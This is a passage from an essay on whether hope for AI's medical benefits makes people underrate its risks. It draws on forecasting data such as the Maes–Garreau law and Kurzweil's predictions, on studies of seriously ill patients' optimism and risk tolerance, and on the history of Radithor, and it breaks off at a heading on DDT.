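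Experiments on what people read about AI address the question more directly. According to Neuroscience News, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination, and some about its potential benefits. The researchers wanted to know whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and found that people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. To test the affect heuristic, researchers would instead check whether people who had read about benefits feared catastrophe less than people who had read nothing about AI.

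Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* that Americans who read about AI presented as social progress supported it more than those who read about it presented as a Pandora's box. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports an experiment in which fear, excitement and perceived benefit to society all affected people's trust in AI. But people's support for AI and trust in it don't measure how risky they think it is.

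No one appears to have run an experiment in which people read about AI cures and then estimate the probability of extinction. The study of family illness proposed earlier could add a group who read that AI will soon cure a disease that neither they nor their relatives are likely to get. If this group's estimates of the danger fell as much as those of people with the illness in their family, a generally good impression of AI would be enough to explain the drop. A larger drop among people with the illness in their family would suggest that their personal stake contributed.

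### Could the pattern be sensible?

People who think a technology is safe because it is useful may be reasoning well, since usefulness is some evidence of safety. The makers of a very useful technology have had the money and the motive to fix its faults, and regulators have probably looked at it. Hardly anyone knows the accident figures for natural gas, for example, but most people know that it heats millions of homes and that governments allow it.

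This could account for part of the pattern in surveys, but it fits the experiments less well. Inference takes thought, so hurrying people should have weakened the pattern, but it seemed to strengthen it, though people may have drawn the inference years ago and remembered the conclusion. And if usefulness persuades people that a thing is safe, learning that it is less useful than they thought should make it look more dangerous, which it didn't in the replication. The affect heuristic makes the same prediction, so this result counts against both explanations. Efendic and colleagues suggest that participants may have known that useless things are rarely dangerous. But someone who reasoned that way should also have realised that governments will tolerate more danger from a very useful thing, so hearing about its benefits should not have made them feel safer.

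The inference may be sensible for natural gas, which has a long safety record, but there is little to support it for superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no regulator has tested one and no manufacturer has corrected its faults. The news that AI may one day cure cancer is evidence of how capable it will be, but not that anyone will be able to control it.

There is a better reason why people who hope for more from AI might fear it less. People have to survive to enjoy the cures, so anyone who doubts that alignment can be solved should expect less good from AI as well as more harm. The engineer imagined earlier, who thinks it can be solved, can be hopeful and unafraid without being swayed by feelings.

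A survey could avoid this problem by asking people how much good AI would do if it stayed under control and, separately, how likely it is to escape control. A technical disagreement about alignment would affect only the second answer. If people who expected more good from a controlled AI also thought it less likely to escape, that disagreement couldn't explain the link, and the affect heuristic would be a more plausible explanation.

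## Do forecasters place advanced AI within their own lifetimes?

No one has yet run such a survey, but people have been publishing dates for the arrival of human-level AI since 1950, and the ages of many of them are known. If hope distorts beliefs about AI, people who want it to save them from dying should tend to expect it within their lifetimes. These dates are not risk estimates, and expecting AI too early doesn't make it look safer. An earlier date ought to be more worrying, because it leaves less time to solve alignment. But the wish to live could still distort the dates people predict, and these are easy to compare with the forecasters' ages.

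### The Maes–Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by having their minds copied into a computer, which is known as mind uploading. They thought a superhuman AI would soon work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until somebody built one. In 1993 she gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had taken everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted the dates they gave beside the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person. Maes never wrote up the talk and didn't keep the data, so nobody can check the chart.

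Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and turned it into a law. He added the name of Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and thought it also affected predictions about other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He stated the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

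Kelly then collected all the dated predictions he could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI changes the world beyond recognition. Half of them placed it within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, since few people reach 100. Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve hope. He suggested that the world now changes too fast for people to picture it after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can picture within their lifetimes.

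The law can mean that people expect the technology at some point before they die, or that they expect it shortly before they die. On the first reading it is too easy to satisfy. A 25-year-old who thinks AI is twenty years away will live to see it, and needs no wishful thinking to say so. Maes's chart supports the second reading, which makes a much sharper prediction:

remaining life expectancy − predicted time to AI ≈ 0, at every age.

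If the law holds and everyone expects to live to 80, a 30-year-old forecaster should say that AI is 50 years away, a 60-year-old should say 20 years, and a 75-year-old should say five. If everyone instead says 20 years, whatever their age, the 60-year-olds' predictions will match the law only by coincidence.

Wishful thinking could also shorten only the forecasts of people who would otherwise expect to die before advanced AI arrives. If several people's honest estimate is thirty years, those under 50 expect to be alive by then and have no reason to change it, while a man of 65 would have to halve his estimate to expect to see advanced AI. This would produce a moderate tendency for older people to give shorter forecasts, and perhaps a shortage of dates just after the forecaster's expected death, but forecasts would not cluster around the expected date of death at every age.

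### Testing the law on published dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

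They could estimate the forecaster's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. In an earlier analysis, which Armstrong described in *AI timeline predictions*, six of the 37 predictions kept (16%) fell in the same window, and most of the others were decades away from it.

For that earlier analysis, Sotala counted each person once and assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their present age if they were already older. Of the 37 people, 16 expected AI before their own deaths, two in the same year and 19 afterwards. About half therefore expected to miss it, which counts against both the loose and the strict readings of the law. A weaker tendency toward wishful thinking is harder to rule out. Ten of the dates fell in the last fifteen years of the forecaster's expected life and six in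 the fifteen years after it. Wishful thinking would produce a difference in this direction, but chance could easily account for a difference of four.

The 22% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions would fall in the window by chance. Shuffling the forecasts among the forecasters many times and counting the matches would give an estimate, but Armstrong and Sotala provide no such baseline. The result also depends on the assumed lifespan. If Sotala had used Kelly's figure of 100, every expected death would have moved by about twenty years, twice the width of the test's window. People who hope that technology will extend their lives may well expect to live longer than an actuary would predict.

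Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, in which many predictions place AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. A popular explanation is that such a date makes forecasters' work seem important, but a wrong prediction won't embarrass them until late in their careers. That would be a bias, but it would come from protecting their reputations and have little to do with wanting to live longer.

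*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reports a simpler test on a later version of the same data. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI was −0.017, whereas under the strict law it would be close to −1. AI Impacts gives no sample size. If it was about 55, the result is compatible with a true correlation from roughly −0.28 to +0.25, which rules out the strict law but not a modest effect of age. A few forecasters who named dates centuries away could also have hidden a pattern among the rest.

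AI Impacts also points out that Maes asked about uploading, which would save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI would not, at least not by itself. The tests therefore show that the law fails for human-level AI, but it could still hold for uploading or for cures for ageing. Nobody seems to have assembled a comparable set of dated predictions for those.

### Surveys of AI researchers

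Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write about it. Surveys reduce this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 1,714 of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Forecasts did not differ significantly by time in the field, which was the closest measure to age that the survey compared with them.

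Even so, this is a weak test of whether people near the end of their lives expect AI sooner. Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so most were probably young. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that in another sample of AI researchers, 68% were 35 or younger and only 17 of 541 were over 55. A researcher aged 35 in 2023 would be 59 in 2047. Most people in such a sample can already expect to be alive at the ordinary forecast date, so hoping to see advanced AI gives them no reason to predict an earlier one.

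The wording of the question also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and asked others for the chance by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. If a change of wording can double a forecast, hope could influence it too, but a small influence would be difficult to detect.

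Health would be a better measure of personal stake than age, but no published study appears to compare people's AI timelines with their health. There also seems to be none on members of cryonics organisations, which freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics members would be an odd group to study anyway, because their unusually strong wish to go on living should make them hope for early AI, but they have also arranged to wait for it if it comes late.

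### Ray Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised longevity escape velocity, has been giving dates for it for about twenty years. Around 2006, a 90-year-old man at a futurists' meeting asked how long he would have to live in order to live forever, and an audience member later recalled Kurzweil answering that it was about ten years. In a 2013 Wall Street Journal interview, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, he said fifteen years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter that shares its title with Amodei's essay, quotes the date he gave at the South by Southwest festival in 2024. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives a slightly later date from his book of that summer. The most recent dates are in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, about a lecture in October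 2025, and Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026).

| When he gave the date | His age | Date for longevity escape velocity | Years ahead | His age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 (as a listener recalled) | 58 | About 2016 | 10 | 68 |
| 2013, interview | 65 | About 2028 | 15 | 80 |
| March 2024, festival talk | 76 | 2029 | 5 | 81 |
| Summer 2024, book | 76 | 2030 | 6 | 82 |
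| October 2025, lecture | 77 | About 2032 | 7 | 84 |
| July 2026, news report | 78 | About 2032 | 6 | 84 |

Kurzweil could reasonably hope to live to all these dates. If people live to 80, as Sotala assumes, the 2013 forecast fits the strict law exactly, and Kurzweil remarked in that interview that he was "right on the cusp". If they live to 100, as Kelly assumes, he would have another twenty years to live after the predicted date.

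The predicted date for escape velocity also moved three years later between March 2024 and October 2025. A reader of Fight Aging! complained in 2013 that it was always fifteen years away, though the gap has since shrunk to about six years. A related prediction has already failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. Gefen reports that most work on slowing ageing still consists of cell studies, animal trials or preliminary research in people.

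His dates for AI have been much steadier. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) expected machines to match human intelligence within thirty years. He said his view had not really changed since a book he wrote in the 1980s, which gave a range of 2020 to 2050. He later settled on 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can, and 2045 for the singularity, when he would be 97.

Kurzweil may rely on evidence when he forecasts computing and on hope when he forecasts medicine. He has a personal motive for that hope. His father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss. He hopes one day to talk to an AI re-creation of his father. But computing has followed measurable trends for decades, and nothing comparable exists for the defeat of ageing, so a forecaster with no wish to live longer might also have revised the medical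 dates more often.

A forecaster who keeps naming the same year for advanced AI may be extrapolating a trend in computing power, as Kurzweil says he does, or he may be setting the date by his own lifespan, since his expected year of death hardly moves as he gets older. To tell which, one would have to compare him with forecasters of other ages who use the same data. Someone thirty years younger should name roughly the same year if the trend sets the date, and a year about thirty years later if lifespan does.

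Kurzweil is also a poor single example, because he is famous partly for making these predictions. Journalists would have less reason to interview an equally clever inventor who expected ageing to end in 2150. If Kurzweil dies too soon, he plans to have his corpse frozen so that later machines can bring back a version of him, and he describes an early death as "a setback". His case shows that a man with a strong wish to survive can keep predicting rescue within his own lifetime after earlier dates have slipped, but it can't show that the wish produced the predictions, or how many other people do the same.

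It is also weak evidence of whether he discounts the risks. MIT News reports that he called the threats from AI real and said people must take them seriously, but added that "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks". Even a reader who thinks all his dates are too early can't infer how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### Early AI no longer means hopeful AI

Maes's colleagues welcomed an early date for superhuman AI because they thought it would save them. Many people who now expect AI soon are afraid of it, including, by Coxon's account, some of those building it. Expecting AI soon and fearing it isn't new. In the same year as Maes's talk, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and, as *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts, described what would follow as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

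Wishful thinking would lead forecasters who are hopeful about AI to expect it sooner and those who fear it to expect it later. In a group containing both, these biases could cancel out and leave the average forecast unchanged, even if many individual forecasts were distorted. AI Impacts suggests avoiding this problem by testing whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Even if they do, wishful thinking is not necessarily the reason, since someone might reasonably think that AI built soon, by today's companies and methods, will turn out better than AI built later by others.

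Forecasters also have more evidence now. Armstrong and Sotala found that some predictions in their database rested only on the forecaster's feelings, and that others simply assumed AI would arrive once computers became fast enough. AI Futures, a forecasting group, now bases its model partly on measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still discusses whether current methods can lead to AGI, and acknowledges that weighing the arguments inherently involves intuition. Hope can still influence that judgement, but anyone who suspects it has can now check a forecast that AGI will arrive soon against the measurements behind it.

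A forecaster's age also matters less when the expected date is close. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, as Hassabis thinks, most 75-year-olds can hope to see it, as 30-year-olds can, without adjusting their forecasts to fit their lifetimes. The two groups may still disagree about how long AI will then take to cure the diseases of old age. A 75-year-old probably can't wait forty years for those cures, as a 30-year-old can, so a wish to be saved would now be easier to detect in predictions about medicine than in predictions about AI.

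## How do seriously ill people and their families judge risk?

If a wish to be saved distorts people's predictions about medicine, the distortion should be easy to find in those who are already ill. Doctors have recorded such patients' expectations for decades, and in some cases they know which expectations are correct. For example, chemotherapy doesn't cure lung or colorectal cancer that has spread to distant organs by diagnosis, though it may ease a patient's symptoms and add weeks or months to her life.

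### What people with incurable cancer expect

Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans with advanced lung or colorectal cancer who had chosen chemotherapy. A few months after diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure from chemotherapy was after talking with their doctors. Only those who answered "not at all likely" counted as understanding their situation. By that standard, 69% of lung cancer patients and 81% of colorectal cancer patients did not understand it.

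The standard is strict because it counts "a little likely" and "don't know" as errors. *Patient expectations of benefit from systemic treatments for metastatic prostate cancer* (2019) used a similar standard, and 41% of the men gave answers it counted as errors, but only 21% thought a cure "very" or "somewhat" likely. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (2023) found that 74% of advanced cancer patients in Spain misjudged their chance of a cure. The error is common, though the figures vary with the disease and the question.

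It is harder to show that hope causes this error. Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of what doctors told their patients. People who rated their doctors' communication most highly were more often wrong, perhaps because patients prefer doctors who soften bad news, or because cheerful people give higher ratings. Poor understanding probably plays a part too. When the researchers counted only the answer "very likely" as an error, college graduates' odds of making it were about half those of people without a high school diploma.

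Relatives may be even more hopeful than patients. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* (2021), 36% of family caregivers and 21% of patients believed at the first round of treatment that it would cure the cancer. Those percentages represent only 13 caregivers and nine patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

All these people overrated a benefit, which can lead to the same choice as underrating a danger. The sick man in the earlier example would accept a 29% chance of catastrophe for ten extra months. If he wrongly expected AI to add forty months to the 24 he has left, he would accept a chance of 40/64, or about 62%, even if he estimated the danger perfectly.

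Weeks and colleagues worry that a false belief in a cure could lead patients to accept treatment they would otherwise refuse. They cite earlier studies in which cancer patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure but would refuse it for a substantially longer life without one. Yet in *Change of genitourinary cancer patients’ perception and expectations* (2022), the share of patients who understood the aim of their treatment rose from 67% in the first course of drugs to 93% in the third, and at every stage more than 80% were willing to be treated. People who reach a third course aren't typical, because they have already agreed to two. Still, many of them were evidently willing to take the drugs without believing in a cure.

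### Misunderstanding, overestimating and hoping

Early-phase trials of cancer drugs mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, and few participants get better. Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, asked 72 people in such trials around New York to compare their own prospects with those of the other participants. On average, they thought that they were more likely than the others to have their cancer controlled by the drug, more likely to see their health improve and less likely to be harmed. Because the study measured how people judged their risk of harm, it bears more directly on AI than the research on chemotherapy does.

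Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) argue in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that statistical artefacts in questions of this kind can make unbiased people look optimistic. They found no real optimism in five studies that controlled for these artefacts. Suppose that five people in a hundred will get a disease and everyone knows who they are. Ninety-five rightly say that their risk is below average. The other five can't offset those answers, because the scale stops at "much more likely", so the group looks too hopeful. For a rare *good* outcome, the same arithmetic makes people look too gloomy. This artefact therefore can't easily explain why Jansen's patients expected the drug to control their cancer, but it might explain why they expected to escape harm, if serious harm was rare in their trials.

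Jansen and colleagues found that 72% of these patients knew the trial's purpose was to gain knowledge that might help future patients, and those who knew this were not significantly less optimistic than the others. Bioethicists call a failure to understand that purpose "therapeutic misconception". Paul Appelbaum and colleagues introduced the term in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients, many of whom thought that researchers had chosen a medicine to suit them, when the choice was random.

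Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, define the therapeutic misconception as not understanding that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not participants also benefit. They exclude overestimating the benefit, because someone can do that while knowing what a trial is for. Some specialists at the workshop behind the paper thought that a trial's only purpose is to help future patients, while others thought that it could also be to help those enrolled.

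A woman might join a trial of a drug that has helped one patient in twenty. If she thinks her doctors chose the dose for her own good, when the trial's protocol set it, she has the therapeutic misconception. If she knows it is research but thinks the drug helps half of those who take it, she has made what bioethicists call a therapeutic misestimation. If she knows the right figure and hopes to be the one in twenty, she has made no mistake.

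The bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady argued in 2003 that this last kind of hope is harmless, and that doctors should even protect it, as long as it doesn't become a misunderstanding. *The role of therapeutic optimism in recruitment to a clinical trial* describes Jansen's reply that they had treated two kinds of optimism as one. The first is an optimistic temperament, which is neither realistic nor unrealistic. The second is a bias, as when a patient accepts that the drug helps one person in twenty but believes, without any medical reason, that her own chance is far better.

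### Do patients believe what they say?

A patient who says she is confident that a treatment will help her may not really think so. In *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 171 trial patients to different questions about their prospects. According to The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*, one group was asked how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the treatment would control their cancer, and another was asked how many people out of 100 it would help. The average answers were 64% for the first question and 43 out of 100 for the second.

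Fitness can't easily explain a gap of 21 points. A patient who is fitter than most might reasonably believe that her own chance is better than average, but random assignment should have made the groups about equally fit. Weinfurt and colleagues suggest that a question about confidence lets people express optimism. In an earlier study by the same group, *Expectations of benefit in early-phase clinical trials* (2008), 60% of the 45 patients who explained their answers mentioned keeping a positive attitude. Duke Health's *Patients' High Expectations of Benefit in Early Stage Clinical Trials* reports that these patients understood the risks but believed a positive attitude might improve their chances.

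This reply explains only part of the optimism, because 43 in 100 is also much higher than past trial results would justify. Talking to a doctor does not reliably lower expectations either. ecancer's *Expectations may not match reality among cancer patients* describes a clinic where staff gave people conservative estimates of what an early-phase trial could do for them. Afterwards, 47% expected their tumours to shrink, a higher share than before.

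A researcher who asked ill people how confident they were that AI will turn out well would have the same difficulty. Some would express confidence to keep their spirits up, and their answers would look like low estimates of risk. It would be better to ask about many cases at once, as Weinfurt's second question did, for example by asking how many of a hundred civilisations like ours would survive if they built superintelligence.

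### How to measure tolerance

To learn how much risk people will accept, researchers usually state the odds and ask for a choice. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly of boys, that destroys the muscles and leads to an early death. A discrete-choice study of parents might include this invented question:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Your son's muscle weakness | Gets worse, but more slowly | Stops getting worse |
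| How long he lives | No change | No change |
| Chance that the treatment kills him | None | 1 in 100 |

*Which treatment would you choose for your son?*

Each parent answers several such questions, with the benefits and risks changed each time. From these choices, the researchers work out how much weight the parents give each feature. Suppose stopping the weakness, rather than slowing it, adds 1.2 points to a treatment's appeal, and each percentage point of fatal risk removes 0.4. The parents would then prefer B until its fatal risk reaches 1.2 ÷ 0.4, or 3%, which is their risk tolerance for that benefit.

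A threshold study measures the figure more directly. If a mother chooses B at a risk of 1%, the interviewer offers it again at 2%, then at 4%, and so on until she refuses. If she accepts 4% and refuses 8%, the highest risk she would accept is between the two.

Stating the odds is meant to keep people's own estimates from affecting their answers, but it may not work. A father who reads "1 in 100" and thinks "not my son" will appear to tolerate a risk he doesn't believe his son faces. The optimism of Jansen's patients suggests this could happen often.

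### What patients and parents accept

Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, described a course of chemotherapy with severe side effects to 100 people newly diagnosed with cancer, 100 similar people without cancer, and doctors and nurses. They asked each person how large a benefit would make the treatment worthwhile.

| Smallest benefit that would justify the treatment (medians) | Cancer patients | People without cancer | Doctors and nurses |
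|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Longer life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

The lowest chance on the scale was 1%, so some patients might have accepted an even smaller one. Fifty of the patients answered again three months into treatment, and their answers had not changed significantly.

The people without cancer had to imagine being in the patients' position, with the same time left, so the patients' shorter life expectancy can't explain this gap. Perhaps people without cancer couldn't imagine that position well, or perhaps being close to death changes what people want. The patients had also gone to a hospital to be considered for chemotherapy, so the sample probably didn't include people determined to refuse it.

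Other patients have wanted a larger benefit before accepting treatment. For *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) interviewed people who had already had chemotherapy and asked them to consider a patient who would live four months without it. If the side effects were severe, including a 1% chance of death, they typically said it would have to add nine months. Some would have taken chemotherapy for an extra week, and others would have refused it even for two extra years.

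Parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy accept substantial risks on their sons' behalf. For *A Community-Engaged Approach to Quantifying Caregiver Preferences for the Benefits and Risks* (2014), Peay, Hollin and colleagues worked with a patients' organisation, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, to survey more than 100 caregivers. Caregivers would risk a serious side effect for a drug that slowed or stopped muscle weakness, even if it didn't lengthen life. According to *How a patient advocacy group developed the first proposed draft guidance document*, the survey informed how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits and risks of Duchenne drugs.

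In *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (2019), 17 parents and six adult patients considered a treatment that would hold the disease steady for eight to ten years. More than half could tolerate a 1% risk of death, but most would wait to have the treatment until they, or their sons, were about to lose an ability they valued highly. They would accept more risk as the disease advanced.

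Patients and their families don't always agree. In interviews for *Preferences for gene therapy in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (2025), six caregivers said they would be willing to use gene therapy in a clinical trial and five said they would not. Among patients, only one was willing and six were not. The sample is very small, but the difference is a reason for caution when someone claims to speak for a sick relative.

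Serious illness does not always make people more willing to accept risk. *Different diseases, different needs* (2024) reports a threshold study of gene therapy for inherited diseases in which harmful substances build up in the body's cells. Among people with Gaucher disease type 1, 80% chose their existing treatment every time, and 42% would accept no risk of even mild side effects. Among 17 men with Fabry disease, 71% chose gene therapy every time. One likely reason is that people who are doing well on an existing treatment have less to gain from a new one. If the same holds for AI, a diagnosis alone is a poor guide to how much danger someone would accept for faster progress, because it also matters whether ordinary medicine can already help them.

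People with multiple sclerosis have faced this kind of decision about a real drug, rather than the imaginary ones in surveys. In February 2005, the makers of natalizumab withdrew it after trial patients developed a brain infection that is often fatal. The estimated risk of infection was about one in a thousand. Patients urged the FDA to let the drug return, and the agency did so in 2006, with strict monitoring. The patients who spoke at the hearings weren't a random sample, but they knew the estimated risk and wanted the drug anyway, so they were accepting the risk rather than underestimating it.

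### Old people who would rather keep their time

Researchers use a time trade-off to test whether the very old, who have little time left and are often in poor health, would give up much of that time to feel well. In the version quoted in Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences in CHF* (2009), the interviewer first asks heart-failure patients whether they would prefer two years in their present health or one day in excellent health. The interviewer then changes the length of time in excellent health until the two options seem equally good to the patient.

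Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients how much of a year of life they would give up to be in excellent health. Fewer than a third called their quality of life excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up no more than one month. On average, they valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. But 6% would have traded the year for two weeks or less in excellent health.

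This conflicts with Slevin's findings less than it might seem to. Slevin's patients would endure misery for a chance of more life, and Tsevat's would put up with poor health for the same reason. Those least willing to give up time for better health were also more likely to want resuscitation. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* (2024) reports similar results from five research centres, where people who valued prolonging life more traded away less of it.

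Old age doesn't always have the same effect on people's willingness to trade years of life for better health. In Ayalon and King-Kallimanis's *Trading years for perfect health* (2010), older Americans, most of them not in hospital, considered ten years in imperfect health worth only 6.9 healthy years. *Preferences for health-related quality of life* (2025), a systematic review, includes a Dutch study in which older people were willing to give up fewer years than younger people, and another in which age made no difference.

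The important point for AI is that we shouldn't assume dying people have nothing to lose, because they may value their remaining time highly. If the sick man values each of his remaining 24 months twice as much as a month added later, he stands to lose the equivalent of 48 months, and the highest risk he would accept falls from 29% to 10/58, or 17%. That is still far more than the healthy woman would accept.

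Relatives often misjudge how much time a patient would give up for better health. In Tsevat's study, a fifth of the people making decisions for patients underestimated how much of a year the patient would want to keep by at least three months. Someone who wants faster AI development for a grandmother's sake may therefore be more willing to risk her remaining time than she is.

### The right to try

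If ill people accept more risk than officials do, that raises the question of whose limit should count. In 2007, an American appeals court ruled that dying patients have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved. Congress later gave them a narrower right in the Right to Try Act of 2018. Someone with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial may ask a company for a drug that has completed only the first phase of testing. The FDA's permission isn't needed, but the company can refuse.

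Supporters of such laws can appeal to Slevin's figures. A healthy regulator is more like the comparison group than the patients, so his idea of an acceptable risk may be wrong for patients whose lives depend on his decision. A patient who takes the drug knowing the odds has made no error for the regulator to correct.

Opponents reply that the FDA already allowed nearly all the requests it received under an older scheme, and that the usual obstacle was a company unwilling to supply the drug. They also doubt that patients know the odds. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (2024) describes a disagreement among ethicists about whether unrealistic optimism undermines a patient's autonomy. Some think it does, because she chooses a treatment and makes other plans based on a false view of what the treatment can do. Others think it does so only if it leads her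 to a choice that clearly conflicts with her own values.

The history of Relyvrio, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), shows why the dispute is hard to settle by results. ALS paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. Patients campaigned for the drug, and the FDA approved it in 2022, based largely on one trial with 137 participants. A larger trial failed to show a benefit in 2024, and the company withdrew the drug. That doesn't prove the patients were unreasonable. For someone who will probably die before the next trial reports, an unproven drug with mild side effects can be a good bet even if it turns out to be useless.

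A patient's view of how much risk is acceptable deserves more deference than her estimate of the odds. How much a few more months are worth is largely her decision, but the chance that a drug will help is a matter of fact, and she can be wrong about it. One compromise is to let patients set their own limits once they understand the odds, but doctors would struggle to judge whether they do, because a patient can recite the correct figure and still believe that it doesn't apply to her.

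### Whose life is at risk?

Someone who takes an experimental drug risks mainly her own life, and she has agreed to do so. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had refused the risk, which is a problem for comparisons with surgery, such as Bostrom's. Even if a dying man may accept a 29% chance of death for himself, it doesn't follow that he may impose it on a child. A girl with seventy years ahead of her, who also stood to gain ten months from faster AI development, would be risking 840 months, so the highest chance of death worth taking for her would be 10/850, or about 1%.

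Parents who agree to a risky treatment for a son with Duchenne muscular dystrophy are risking someone else's life, and most people think that is acceptable. But the boy himself stands to benefit, his parents have a duty to act in his interests, and regulators and ethics committees limit what they can agree to. None of these conditions applies when a sick man wants faster AI development that could endanger a healthy stranger on another continent.

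Clinical trials also limit the harm from mistakes. Researchers give a new drug to a few people at a low dose and stop if they see problems, and participants can leave at any time. AI companies can also test their systems in stages, but if a superintelligence escaped control, nobody could opt out of the consequences.

Consent alone can't settle how fast to develop AI, because people who would die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a delay, just as others haven't agreed to the risks of moving faster. Those who would die waiting can still claim that their deaths should count when others decide. The medical studies support that claim by showing how badly healthy people can misjudge what the sick would choose, but this doesn't entitle the sick to choose for everyone.

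## Did the promise of earlier technologies hide their hazards?

Like patients who accept danger in the hope of better health, whole countries have taken up technologies that promised cures or plenty, and some of those technologies killed people. These deaths don't by themselves show that hope blinded people then or is doing so again with AI, because a hazard can go unchecked for other reasons. Sellers may hide it to protect their profits, scientists may not have discovered it yet, or officials may know about it but lack the power to act. The case for blaming hope is strongest where people with nothing to sell heard a warning and dismissed it.

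### Radium water

In the 1920s an American businessman, William Bailey, sold radium dissolved in distilled water under the name Radithor. HistoryNet quotes an advertisement that called radioactivity "the greatest therapeutic force known to mankind". According to *Radithor and the era of mild radium therapy*, Radithor was advertised for more than 150 diseases, and customers around the world bought over 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Each bottle cost a dollar, and ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* puts the profit margin at about 400%.

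In 1925 doctors reported that women who painted luminous watch dials had died after swallowing radium from brushes they pointed with their lips. Two years later Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh sportsman, began drinking Radithor, a radium tonic. He drank 1,000 to 1,500 bottles, by an estimate Daugherty cites. His teeth fell out, surgeons removed most of his upper jaw, and he died in 1932.

Profit is enough to explain why Bailey sold the tonic. Time reported that a Chicago court had fined him years earlier over a quack aphrodisiac. But profit doesn't explain why Byers sent cases of Radithor to his friends, or fully explain why his doctor insisted after Byers's death that the water was harmless and that he had drunk as much of it himself. The doctor had a reputation to protect, but if he did drink that much, he probably believed it was safe. Radium did shrink some tumours, and that success may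 have made a radium tonic seem safe as well, through the affect heuristic.

At the time, American sellers did not have to show that a medicine was safe, so the Federal Trade Commission had to pursue Bailey over his advertising. In December 1931 it ordered him to stop calling Radithor harmless. Byers's death led to controls on radioactive medicines. Hope made customers willing to drink radium, but a law requiring safety tests would probably have kept it off the market regardless.

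### DDT

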